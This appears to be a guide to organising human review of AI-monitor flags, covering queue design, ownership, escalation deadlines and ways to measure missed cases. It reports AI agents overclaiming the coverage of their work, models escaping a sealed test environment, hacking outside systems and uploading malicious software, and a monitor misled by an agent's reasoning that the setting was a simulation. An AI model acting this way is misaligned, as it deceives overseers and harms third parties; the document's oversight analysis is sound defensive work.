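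Claiming a case doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it properly. In Hive's software, posts that the moderator doesn't select get a default action, which is "No Action" unless the customer changes it. A post that the moderator overlooked therefore leaves the queue looking as if someone had approved it. When more than 10,000 posts are waiting, new posts replace the oldest ones, which also get no action by default. Hive gives no figures on how often claims expire or how much work moderators repeat as a result.

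### One named owner instead of a team

A programmer at Meta needs at least one colleague to accept a code change before it can go into the company's software. The programmer can ask a particular person or a whole team. If they ask a team, diffusion of responsibility may delay the review.

In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), Rigby, Rogers and colleagues tested whether naming a person would help. In spring 2023, they randomly split 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. In one group, whenever an author had asked only a team for a review, software also assigned one person, chosen at random from its model's three top-ranked reviewers.

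Code changes in that group spent 11.6% less time in review, including waiting but excluding the time authors spent on revisions. Reviewers did not spend significantly less time looking at each change, so there was no sign that they rushed. Rigby and colleagues also found no significant slowdown in reviews that already had a named person, although one developer had worried that the new assignments would delay other reviews. Meta then adopted the method for all changes assigned only to a team.

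The trial is strong evidence that naming a person speeds up reviews, though it's less clear why. Rigby and colleagues attribute the gain to a weaker bystander effect, but the software also picked people who were likely to be suitable. In an earlier trial of the same model, at least one of its top three choices helped review 73% of changes. Naming a random team member might have helped less. The later trial also didn't measure whether reviewers caught more faults.

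AI flags may need an owner even more than code changes do. An engineer who submits a code change wants it approved and can chase the team. Usually nobody is waiting for an answer about a flag, so a flag the whole team ignores may stay ignored. Meta also kept the team on each review, so a colleague could step in if the named person didn't respond. A flag queue could likewise name an owner for each case and keep the case visible to everyone.

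### One queue or five

A team could go further and give each reviewer a separate queue. Standard queueing theory advises against this. Suppose that 90 flags a day arrive at random times and each of the five reviewers can finish 20. (If 100 arrived, the team would have no spare time and its backlog would tend to keep growing.) If software deals the flags at random into five queues, each reviewer receives λ = 18 flags a day and can finish μ = 20. In the standard model, where reading times also vary randomly, the average wait before someone starts reading is

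λ / [μ(μ − λ)] = 18 / (20 × 2) = 0.45 working days

or 3.6 hours. If the same reviewers share one queue, the average wait is about 37 minutes. Separate queues are slower because one reviewer can be idle while flags wait for another. Shoppers can move to an empty checkout, but as the University of Pennsylvania's *When several lines are better than one* points out, jobs that already belong to someone can't move by themselves.

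An emergency department in northern California did better with separate queues than with a shared one (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013, *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*). Until August 2008, patients waited in a shared queue, and a nurse assigned each one to a doctor only when a bed became free. After that, the nurse assigned a doctor as soon as the patient had been assessed. Each doctor also got a fixed set of beds and could see on a screen which waiting patients were theirs.

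The published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* compares these patients with those in a part of the department that kept the old system. Separate queues shortened the average stay by 17%, or 39 minutes for a typical patient of medium severity. The wait for a doctor fell by only four minutes, so most of the time was saved after treatment began. In interviews, doctors suggested that they had managed their patients and beds more actively because both were now clearly theirs.

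In the 2013 draft, Song and colleagues checked whether doctors had saved time by giving worse care. They found no significant change in how often doctors ordered X-rays or admitted patients to the hospital, and deaths in the department did not rise. Doctors also discharged patients slightly faster near the end of their shifts. Under the old system, a doctor who slowed down could leave waiting patients to the next shift.

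The study doesn't refute queueing theory, because the old system was not the efficient shared queue that the theory describes. In both systems, the nurse assigned doctors in a fixed rotation, however busy each one was, so a patient could get a busy doctor while another doctor had time. Separate queues also had the drawback that the theory predicts. One doctor recalled that at first, patients sometimes sat in the waiting room although a bed was open.

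For AI flags, the results suggest sharing the unread flags but giving each reviewer a separate list of open cases. It makes little difference who first reads a flag, and a shared queue gets it to a free reviewer soonest. Once a reviewer has opened it, progress depends on someone chasing an engineer for an answer or getting an agent paused, much as a doctor chases test results. This follow-up probably benefits most from having one owner.

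### Cases that reviewers can't choose

Even when reviewers claim cases from a shared queue, they can leave the hard ones to each other. *As patients wait for imaging results* (Morrissette, 2023) describes a study of 115 radiologists who worked from home and chose scans from a shared list. They earned a set amount for each scan, however long it took. In data on 2.1 million scans from 62 hospitals, the radiologists often picked low-priority scans that paid well for the effort while higher-priority ones waited. Delays were most common among scans that mattered for reasons other than medical urgency, such as when a patient needed the result to go home and free a bed. The radiologists did not appear to neglect medically urgent scans.

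Giving each reviewer a separate list doesn't prevent this. *Discretionary Task Ordering* analysed 2.4 million readings by radiologists who received cases at random but could change the order of their own lists. They moved quick cases and similar cases to the front, and both habits made them less productive overall. They worked faster when similar cases happened to arrive together, so the loss seems to have come from the time they spent choosing.

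Facebook's software chooses which post each content moderator reviews next. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how, when a moderator becomes free, the software picks a queue and assigns them the most important post in it. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), the ranking depends on how many people will probably see the post, how severe the violation may be and how long the review will take. The moderator can keep the post up, remove it, transfer it to another queue or put it back. Putting a post back is useful if the moderator lacks the right expertise, but it also allows the kind of skipping that Reddit moderators described. A flag queue should therefore require a reason for putting a flag back and record who gave it.

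Radiologists at Texas Children's Hospital had complained that some colleagues preferred the quicker scans, so the hospital tried assigning non-urgent scans automatically. *Automated Assignment Tool May Make Radiologists’ Workloads More Equitable* (McKee, 2021) reports that this evened out workloads and also sped up the urgent scans. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it was a conference result from one hospital.

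Automatic assignment can also reward slow work. Chan (2016), in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard*, compared two systems in an emergency department. In one, a nurse assigned each patient to a doctor. In the other, the nurse sent patients to a pair of doctors, who divided them up. Chan's 2014 draft, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians*, found that doctors were 11–15% faster when they divided the patients themselves, with no measurable difference in quality. Under the nurse's system, doctors kept patients longer when they expected more to arrive, apparently to look busy and avoid new ones. They did this much less when a colleague worked beside them.

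Reviewers who get a new flag whenever they finish one have a reason to slow down. Measuring flags per hour would discourage this but encourage skimming. Chan's results suggest that letting reviewers see each other's open cases could help, because a colleague can judge better than a manager whether a case is taking long because the transcript is difficult or because the reviewer is slow. This may work less well in a large remote team than it did for two doctors working in the same area.

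People may also dislike having no choice. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that marked student tests. Some talked about choosing the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check. They wanted some freedom in how they worked, but were frustrated when nobody had told them exactly what they were responsible for. One group chose to give up some freedom to make its role clearer. These were short workshops, and reviewers who do the job for months may feel differently.

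A milder option is to limit which cases reviewers can choose. Bernardo Quiroga, one of the researchers who studied the home-working radiologists, suggests hiding well-paid routine scans when other scans are about to miss their deadlines. In a flag queue, software could hide short transcripts whenever a longer one has waited too long.

### Deadlines that pass a case upwards

A deadline addresses cases that someone reads but nobody resolves. If the owner hasn't decided by a set time, the case passes automatically to a named person with more authority. At Target, the attackers' software stayed in place because nobody decided to remove it. With a deadline, someone senior would have had to review the case.

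A time limit does little if no particular person has to act when it passes. The company that ran the radiologists' shared list had promised its customers a certain turnaround time, but the radiologists, who chose which scans to read, had made no such promise, and many scans still came back late.

Deadlines can also catch cases that get lost between people. In the earlier example, about 19% of cases got lost over four handovers. Suppose the sender still owns the case until the recipient accepts it, and a reminder recovers nine out of ten lost handovers. The chance of losing a case at each handover then falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the share lost over all four falls to about 2%.

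Facebook's software can also use waiting time to decide what people read next. Makhijani and colleagues give a simple formula:

priority = chance that the case will need escalation + α × (a term that grows as the case waits)

If α is zero, a case that looks minor can wait for as long as more worrying ones keep arriving. In the simulations, a higher α meant that fewer cases missed their deadlines, but cases that needed escalation waited longer. A team has to choose between these two kinds of delay, and it can use a simulation to see both before changing the real queue.

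However, simulations can be too optimistic about how people will respond. When Rigby and colleagues replayed past code reviews with software that favoured less busy reviewers, the recent workload of its top choice was 73% lower. In a live trial it was only 18% lower, partly because code authors ignored suggestions they thought unsuitable.

Too short a deadline can overwhelm the lead who takes escalated cases. A lead who needs 24 minutes per case can handle only 20 a day, so if 25 of the 100 flags are escalated, the lead becomes the new bottleneck. Reviewers may also learn to let hard cases run out of time, or to close them as harmless just before the deadline. A team could watch for both by checking what happens to cases in their last few minutes.

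The team also has to decide what happens while a flag is waiting for a decision. If an agent may be causing harm, the safest default is usually to pause it. Pausing causes little disruption if the agent was tidying up test files, but a lot if it was running a service that customers depend on. There appears to be no published trial of escalation deadlines in a review queue, so the case for them rests mainly on incidents like the one at Target and on this kind of reasoning.

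### Second reviewers who don't know they are second

When a team wants a second opinion on a case, the queue can hide the first review. After a reviewer closes the case, the software puts it back as if it were new, without the verdict or notes, and never offers it to the same person. The second reviewer then has no colleague's answer to rely on, which was enough to prevent loafing in the Berlin experiments.

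This is hard to arrange once the first reviewer has acted on a case. If someone has already asked an engineer about the logging tool, the second reviewer will probably find the engineer's reply. It works best for cases that the first reviewer closed as harmless, and any missed harm would also be among those cases.

Each blind review requires a full reading, so a team has time for them in only a small share of cases, mostly the riskiest. Reviewers also can't discuss a case until both verdicts are in, though participants in the study by Faas and colleagues wanted to talk to each other about odd cases. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing the strangest student answers, and a team could have a similar board for closed cases.

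### A process for five reviewers and 100 flags

These methods can be combined for the running example. The times below are guesses that a team would need to adjust.

1. Software groups flags about the same event before anyone can claim them. Suppose this turns the 100 flags into 85 cases.
2. The software ranks the cases by risk, with extra weight for those that have waited longest. All five reviewers can see the list, so they can still spot clusters of related flags, but they can't choose from it.
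3. A free reviewer receives the highest-ranked case that suits their knowledge, and a virology transcript goes to the virologist. The claim lasts 30 minutes and the reviewer can renew it. If a claim on the same case lapses twice, the case goes to the duty lead, a role that the reviewers take in turn.
4. The reviewer owns the case until they close it with a written reason or a named colleague accepts it.
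5. The owner can pause an agent without asking anyone. Actions that are harder to undo, such as reporting a user to the police, need a second person's agreement.
6. If the owner hasn't decided within two hours, the case passes to the duty lead. An hour later it passes to a named manager. A suspicious agent stays paused in the meantime.
7. Each day, the software sends five of the riskiest cases that reviewers closed as harmless for a blind second review. If the two reviewers disagree, the duty lead decides.

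| Work | Hours per day |
|---|---|
| Reading 85 cases once | 34 |
| Following up serious cases | 3 |
| Blind second reviews | 2 |
| Duty lead's decisions | 1 |
| Total | 40 |

Grouping the flags frees the time for everything beyond the first readings. Without grouping, the first readings alone would take all 40 hours, and the team would have to leave some flags unread to make time for the other work.

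Even this timetable leaves little spare time. In an example by Makhijani and colleagues, moving one queue to another site raised the share of time that reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to finish a case rose about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds. On a busy day, the five reviewers should therefore postpone the second reviews before any other work. If they postpone them every day, they need more staff or fewer flags.

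Shift changes need their own rule. Chan found in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* that doctors take on fewer patients near the end of a shift and spend less time on those they accept. The California hospital gave its doctors no new patients in their last two hours. The review team could assign only short cases in the last hour of a shift and require departing reviewers to name a new owner for each case they leave open.

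If each reviewer catches 80% of the serious cases they read, the team will find 2.4 of the three serious cases a day by reading everything once. If the reviewers each picked 20 flags at random, they would find about 1.7. The five second reviews would find roughly one more serious case every 12 working days, assuming that two of the three are among the 20 riskiest cases and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. That is a small gain for two hours of work a day, but second reviews, like seeded cases, would also help show how often the first readers make mistakes.

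### What this process would still miss

The team would still miss a serious case about every two days, because the process can't make people better at recognising harm. It also can't catch harm that the monitor never flagged. It could include feedback on each person's results, which made people check more carefully in the Berlin experiments.

Grouping flags adds a risk. If the software wrongly combines a dangerous event with a harmless one, a reviewer may close both after reading only the harmless one. The reviewer should be able to see every flag in a group and split the group.

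The process also needs a rule for days when 200 flags arrive. If the team always reads the highest-ranked cases first, it may never look at the lowest-ranked ones, and it won't learn whether the ranking is wrong. Makhijani and colleagues describe reserving a percentage of reviewers' time for lower-priority queues. In their simulations, strict ranking did better when reviewers were scarce, and reserving time did better when there were more reviewers. An overloaded team should probably spend most of its time at the top of the list, but it could choose one reading in ten at random from the rest. It should also record the remaining flags as unread.

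A deadline can't correct a manager's bad decision. If the manager reads the case in time and wrongly decides to do nothing, the harm continues even though every step worked as intended. The record would at least show who decided and what the owner had recommended, both of which OpenAI and the people suing it over Tumbler Ridge still dispute.

### When the owner is a scapegoat

Naming one owner makes each case depend on one person, which is the weakness that extra reviewers were supposed to remove. Suppose that an owner who recognises a serious case fails to follow it up 10% of the time, through illness, overload or forgetfulness. This is barely better than the 13% chance that nobody acts when five reviewers share the duty in the volunteer's dilemma. Most of the improvement comes from the deadline, after which responsibility for an unhandled case passes to the duty lead. If the duty lead also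 fails 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both fail in only 1% of cases.

A named owner is also easy to blame. Suppose a reviewer has 24 minutes for a 300-page transcript and misses something on page 240. The reviewer's name is in the log beside the decision to close the case. Managers could attribute the miss to the reviewer's carelessness, even though they set the workload.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person formally reviews an AI system's work but can't exercise independent judgment. They still recommend naming people responsible for a system's safety, but they also want reviewers to have enough time, access to the original evidence, the power to override the system and protection from pressure within the organisation. A reviewer without these can do little to prevent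 a failure but can still be blamed for it. Kasneci and Kasneci argue for these conditions but don't test them.

Responsibility can be stressful even before anything goes wrong. Some people who oversaw the AI grader felt so responsible for its mistakes that they were willing to work evenings or weekends to check everything. Another felt safer about decisions when sharing the responsibility. An anxious owner might escalate every doubtful case, which would protect the owner but overload the duty lead.

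A fairer rule is to make the owner responsible for getting a case decided, not for every harm that follows. An owner who reads the transcript, records their doubts and passes the case on in time has done the job, even if the duty lead makes the wrong decision. The log should record how long the owner had, what evidence they could see and whether anyone refused a request for help. If a reviewer asked for two hours to read the 300-page transcript and the manager allowed 24 minutes, the log should also include the manager's name.

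## How can an organisation measure what its reviewers miss?

Wrongly closing a serious flag leaves the same record as rightly closing a false alarm. To count the wrong closures, an organisation has to reread cases, plant cases whose answers it already knows, or search its old records for evidence of harm. All of this takes time away from the queue, so organisations may be tempted to rely on figures the software already collects, such as cases closed, time per case and how often reviewers agree.

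### Figures that look good while a team fails

If the five reviewers in the running example pick flags at random, they complete 100 readings a day, the same number as with perfect coordination, so a count of completed readings would not show that a third of the queue is unread. The average time to close a case leaves out every case that is still open. If the team closes 95 short flags within an hour each and leaves five long ones open for a month, the average is still under an hour. Both figures also improve when reviewers skim.

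High agreement can be a sign of carelessness, so a manager who judges reviewers by agreement may prefer a careless pair to a conscientious one. On a day with three serious flags among 100, two reviewers who close everything unread agree every time. Two conscientious reviewers who each catch 80% of the serious flags, and each wrongly act on 5% of the harmless ones, agree only about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent.

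Reviewers' own accounts of their work can also mislead, even if every word is true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents by having them review files with planted defects. One agent reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payment system. This was true, but it had never opened 85 of them and found only two of the four defects. Another agent wrote that it had evaluated 210 items in a backlog. It had opened 24 of 519 files and found none of the three defects. Coverage figures should therefore come from a log of what each reviewer opened, though even a log can't show whether the reviewer paid attention, as the circuit-board experiment demonstrated.

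A team can't rely on a miss rate measured elsewhere, because miss rates can vary widely even within one kind of work. Researchers who summarise medical evidence often screen thousands of papers for relevant studies. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites earlier work in which people screening alone missed a median of 5% of relevant studies, with a range of 0 to 58%.

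### Estimating misses from two readers

Biologists can estimate the size of a fish population, including the fish they never see, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Petersen devised the method in 1896 in a Danish fjord. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, point out that it works for any search that two people make separately.

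Suppose two reviewers read the same flags without seeing each other's verdicts. The first finds 30 serious cases and the second finds 24, and 18 cases are on both lists. The first reviewer therefore caught 18 of the second reviewer's 24 cases, or 75%. If that rate holds for all serious cases, the first reviewer's 30 are 75% of the total, which is

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Between them, the reviewers found 36 different cases (30 + 24 − 18), so both missed about four. The second reviewer caught 18 of the first reviewer's 30 cases, an estimated catch rate of 60%.

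The estimate of four missed cases is rough. Webster and Kemp show that the usual estimates are often too low when the numbers are small. Under a simple assumption about which totals were plausible beforehand, their exact formula gives an average of 5.7 missed cases with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the true number could easily be two or nine.

The error can be much larger if some cases are harder to catch than others. Suppose that, besides the 40 serious cases above, there are 20 in which the agent's excuse is so good that it fools both reviewers. The reviewers still find 30 and 24 cases, with 18 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 40. That implies they missed four cases, when they actually missed 24 of the 60.

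Milder overlap also makes the formula underestimate missed cases. If two reviewers each catch 80 of 100 serious cases, and their mistakes have the correlation of 0.25 used earlier, they find 68 cases in common and 92 in total. The formula estimates a total of 94, which implies that both reviewers missed two cases, when they actually missed eight.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested capture-recapture formulas on documents with a known number of mistakes. Software professionals at NASA had searched the documents separately, and the researchers combined their results to simulate every possible team of a given size. The formulas usually underestimated the number of mistakes, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four readers. With four or five readers, the best formulas were those that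 allowed for some mistakes being harder to spot, and their median error was between 5% and 16%.

Few teams can assign four readers to each flag, but an estimate from two readers can still help a team decide whether to reread a batch. El Emam and Laitenberger simulated that decision in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (1999). A version of the capture-recapture formula adjusted for small numbers led to better decisions than the common practice of never rereading. The estimate tends to be low, so a team has good reason to reread if the estimate is already worrying.

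Comparing two reviewers' findings can't show how much those findings depend on each other, so a third source is valuable. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for counting cases of disease, partly because the hospital doctors who record a diagnosis in one database often report it to the others too. For AI flags, the third source could be complaints from engineers, who notice problems without reading the queue.

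Pairing a person with an AI reviewer may instead make the estimate too high. *PROBE* (2026) found that AI coding agents find different bugs from those that software maintainers fix. Two reviewers who look for different things will have few cases in common. With six in common instead of 18, the formula would give a total of 120. False alarms inflate the estimate as well, so someone has to confirm each case before it counts.

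The method takes a lot of time for a small team. The five reviewers see about 40 serious cases in 13 working days, and reading every flag from that period a second time would take more than 500 hours. Rereading only the 20 riskiest flags each day would take 160 hours over 20 working days, but the estimate would then apply only to those flags. The second reader also has to see cases that the first one marked as serious. The previous section's blind second reviews cover only closed cases, so they can't produce the overlap required by the formula.

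### Seeded cases and airport X-rays

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that the organisation places in the queue. As Briand and colleagues recount, Mills proposed something similar for software in 1972. If testers find 40 of 50 planted bugs, their catch rate is 80%, so if they also find 12 real bugs, the estimated total of real bugs is 15. Later researchers objected that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones, which would make the estimate too low.

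Airports use seeded cases on a large scale. Screeners who search baggage X-rays almost never see a real bomb, which makes them more likely to miss one. Software called threat image projection therefore inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-rays of some real bags, typically 1–4% of them. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted the item. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without it. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few of these images.

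Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million inserted images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who did better on the images were also more likely to catch the real items. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the images. Scores on the images are therefore useful for comparing screeners or following a trend, but they overstate how many real threats screeners catch.

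Comparing individuals also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, if the images were not too easy. Nearly 500 were needed for the precision that testing experts ideally want when a result affects someone's job.

Screeners' scores on the inserted images rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but the study could not show whether screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images.

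Screeners can also recognise a test because the image looks wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. The proportion was 65% for items inserted among loose objects in a tray and 8% for items inserted into bags.

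These flaws may matter less than they seem to. The same researchers later asked 83 other screeners to search the images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). They found that threats at an odd angle to the other objects were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through objects were not. They estimate that without the oddly angled threats, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. A more serious danger is that screeners learn to look for flaws that real bombs don't have.

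A fake transcript could be easier to recognise than a fake bomb, because reviewers often leave the queue to look for context. If someone had only written a scene in which an agent switches off a logging tool, the server's records would show no trace of it. Having an agent really switch off a spare logging tool would be better, because the records would then exist. A case placed directly in the queue tests only the reviewers, while a case placed in the agents' ordinary traffic also tests whether the monitor flags it and the filters let it through.

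One seeded case per reviewer per day would take two of the running team's 40 hours. After 20 working days, the team would have 100 results. If the reviewers caught 80 of them, their true catch rate on such cases would probably be between 71% and 87%. Reaching 100 cases for each reviewer would take about five months.

Seeded cases can also measure how reviewers affect each other. Suppose 100 seeded cases each go to one reviewer, and another 100 each go to two reviewers who know about each other. Reviewers working alone catch 80%, while each reviewer in a pair catches 60%, and both miss 22 of the 100. The drop from 80% to 60% indicates loafing. Independent reviewers with a 60% catch rate would both miss only 16, so the six extra joint misses suggest shared blind spots and correspond to a correlation of 0.25 between the two reviewers' misses. With this many cases, the drop in catch rate would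 be unmistakable, but the six extra joint misses could be chance.

### Random audits of closed cases

In an audit, someone judges a sample of finished cases again. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* (2024) describes regular audits of a sample of its moderators' decisions to check whether they apply its policies consistently and to find gaps in the policies. Consistency is a limited goal for reviewing AI flags, because reviewers can be consistent while all accepting the same bad excuse.

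The number of audits a team needs depends on how common mistakes are. If a fraction f of closed cases are mistakes, one randomly chosen case is sound with probability 1 − f, and k of them are all sound with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one mistake is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) use this calculation in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that independent auditors question AI researchers about work that AI systems did for them, to test whether the researchers understand it. If a quarter of the items would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

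Mistakes in a flag queue are much rarer. The five reviewers close about 97 flags a day as harmless. If they catch 80% of the three serious flags each day, about 0.6% of those closures are mistakes. The last column below assumes 24 minutes per audit.

| Closed cases that are mistakes | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Hours for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 7 |
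| 5% | 45 | 90 | 36 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 | 184 |
| 0.6% | 383 | 766 | 306 |

These numbers also depend on mistakes being independent and on the auditor recognising every one. An auditor with the same blind spots as the reviewers will miss some.

A clean audit can therefore mean very little. Even if the team closed every flag unread, including all the serious ones, only 3% of its closures would be mistakes, and an audit of 90 random closures would find none of them about 6% of the time. Random audits are better at finding common faults, such as closures with no written reason or closures where nobody opened the transcript.

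To find rare mistakes, the team should audit risky cases more often. If two of the three serious flags are among the day's 20 riskiest, about 210 audits of closed cases from that group would give the same 99% chance as 766 from the whole queue. Bodkin and colleagues also recommend using signs of risk to choose audits when failures are rare, while choosing some at random so that trends are meaningful.

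### Searching old records again

An organisation has to search the original transcripts to find harm that never entered the queue, because auditing closed flags can't uncover it. Anthropic did so after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. This first search covered about 141,000 test runs and turned up the three hacking incidents mentioned earlier.

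That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Staff discovered the missed runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The runs included a fourth incident, from about seven months earlier in January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems.

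Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A sweep that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the sweep.

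What a search misses depends partly on what it looks for. Anthropic checked whether its newer after-the-fact monitors would have caught the three original incidents. They would have missed the one it considers most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, because Claude's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as only a simulation. The sweep did find this incident, perhaps because its first stage looked for network addresses, which an agent's explanation can't change.

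An organisation can run a search like this only if it has kept the transcripts. The Next Web points out that nobody could find the harmful exchanges from Anthropic's eleven-month gap in monitoring contractors without returning to the raw transcripts. Keeping every user conversation intrudes on users' privacy, so a company might reasonably keep its own agents' transcripts for much longer than its users' conversations.

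OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first of Anthropic's discoveries, and the work for METR prompted the second. A company could search its old records on a schedule instead of waiting for an outside prompt, and search them again whenever its monitors improve or another company reports a new kind of incident.

### Five measures for a shared queue

A team can calculate four of these measures from the queue's own records. The other requires seeded cases.

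| Measure | How to calculate it | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Share never read | Flags that no reviewer opened, divided by all flags the monitor raised | Unread cases |
| Duplicate rate | Unplanned repeat readings, divided by all readings | Accidental duplicate review |
| Age of the oldest open cases | Time since the monitor raised each of the ten oldest | Hard cases that everyone skips, and cases without an owner |
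| Catch rate on seeded cases, alone and in pairs | Seeded cases caught, divided by seeded cases read | Social loafing and shared blind spots |
| Time from first reading to decision | Hours from the first opening to a recorded decision | Diffusion of responsibility and stalled escalations |

The share of flags never read should include those that a filter discarded. The team should calculate this share twice, once counting only what people read and once also counting what AI reviewers read. The two figures would be very different at Anthropic, where people read few of the flags. The team should also group flags about the same event before calculating this share or the duplicate rate, or it will overlook some duplicated work.

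When an organisation measures the time to a decision, it has to include undecided cases at their current age, or the figure will leave out the worst delays. It also has to measure the time to a first reading separately, because nearly all of a delay can come after someone opens the flag, as it did in the case where OpenAI's agent contacted an outside chatbot.

The first two measures are most useful together, because they can distinguish a badly organised team from one that is too small. In the overloaded queue of 200 flags described earlier, the share never read is 60% and the duplicate rate is 20%, so with better coordination the team would read some of the flags it now misses. If the duplicate rate were zero, only more reviewers or fewer flags would help.
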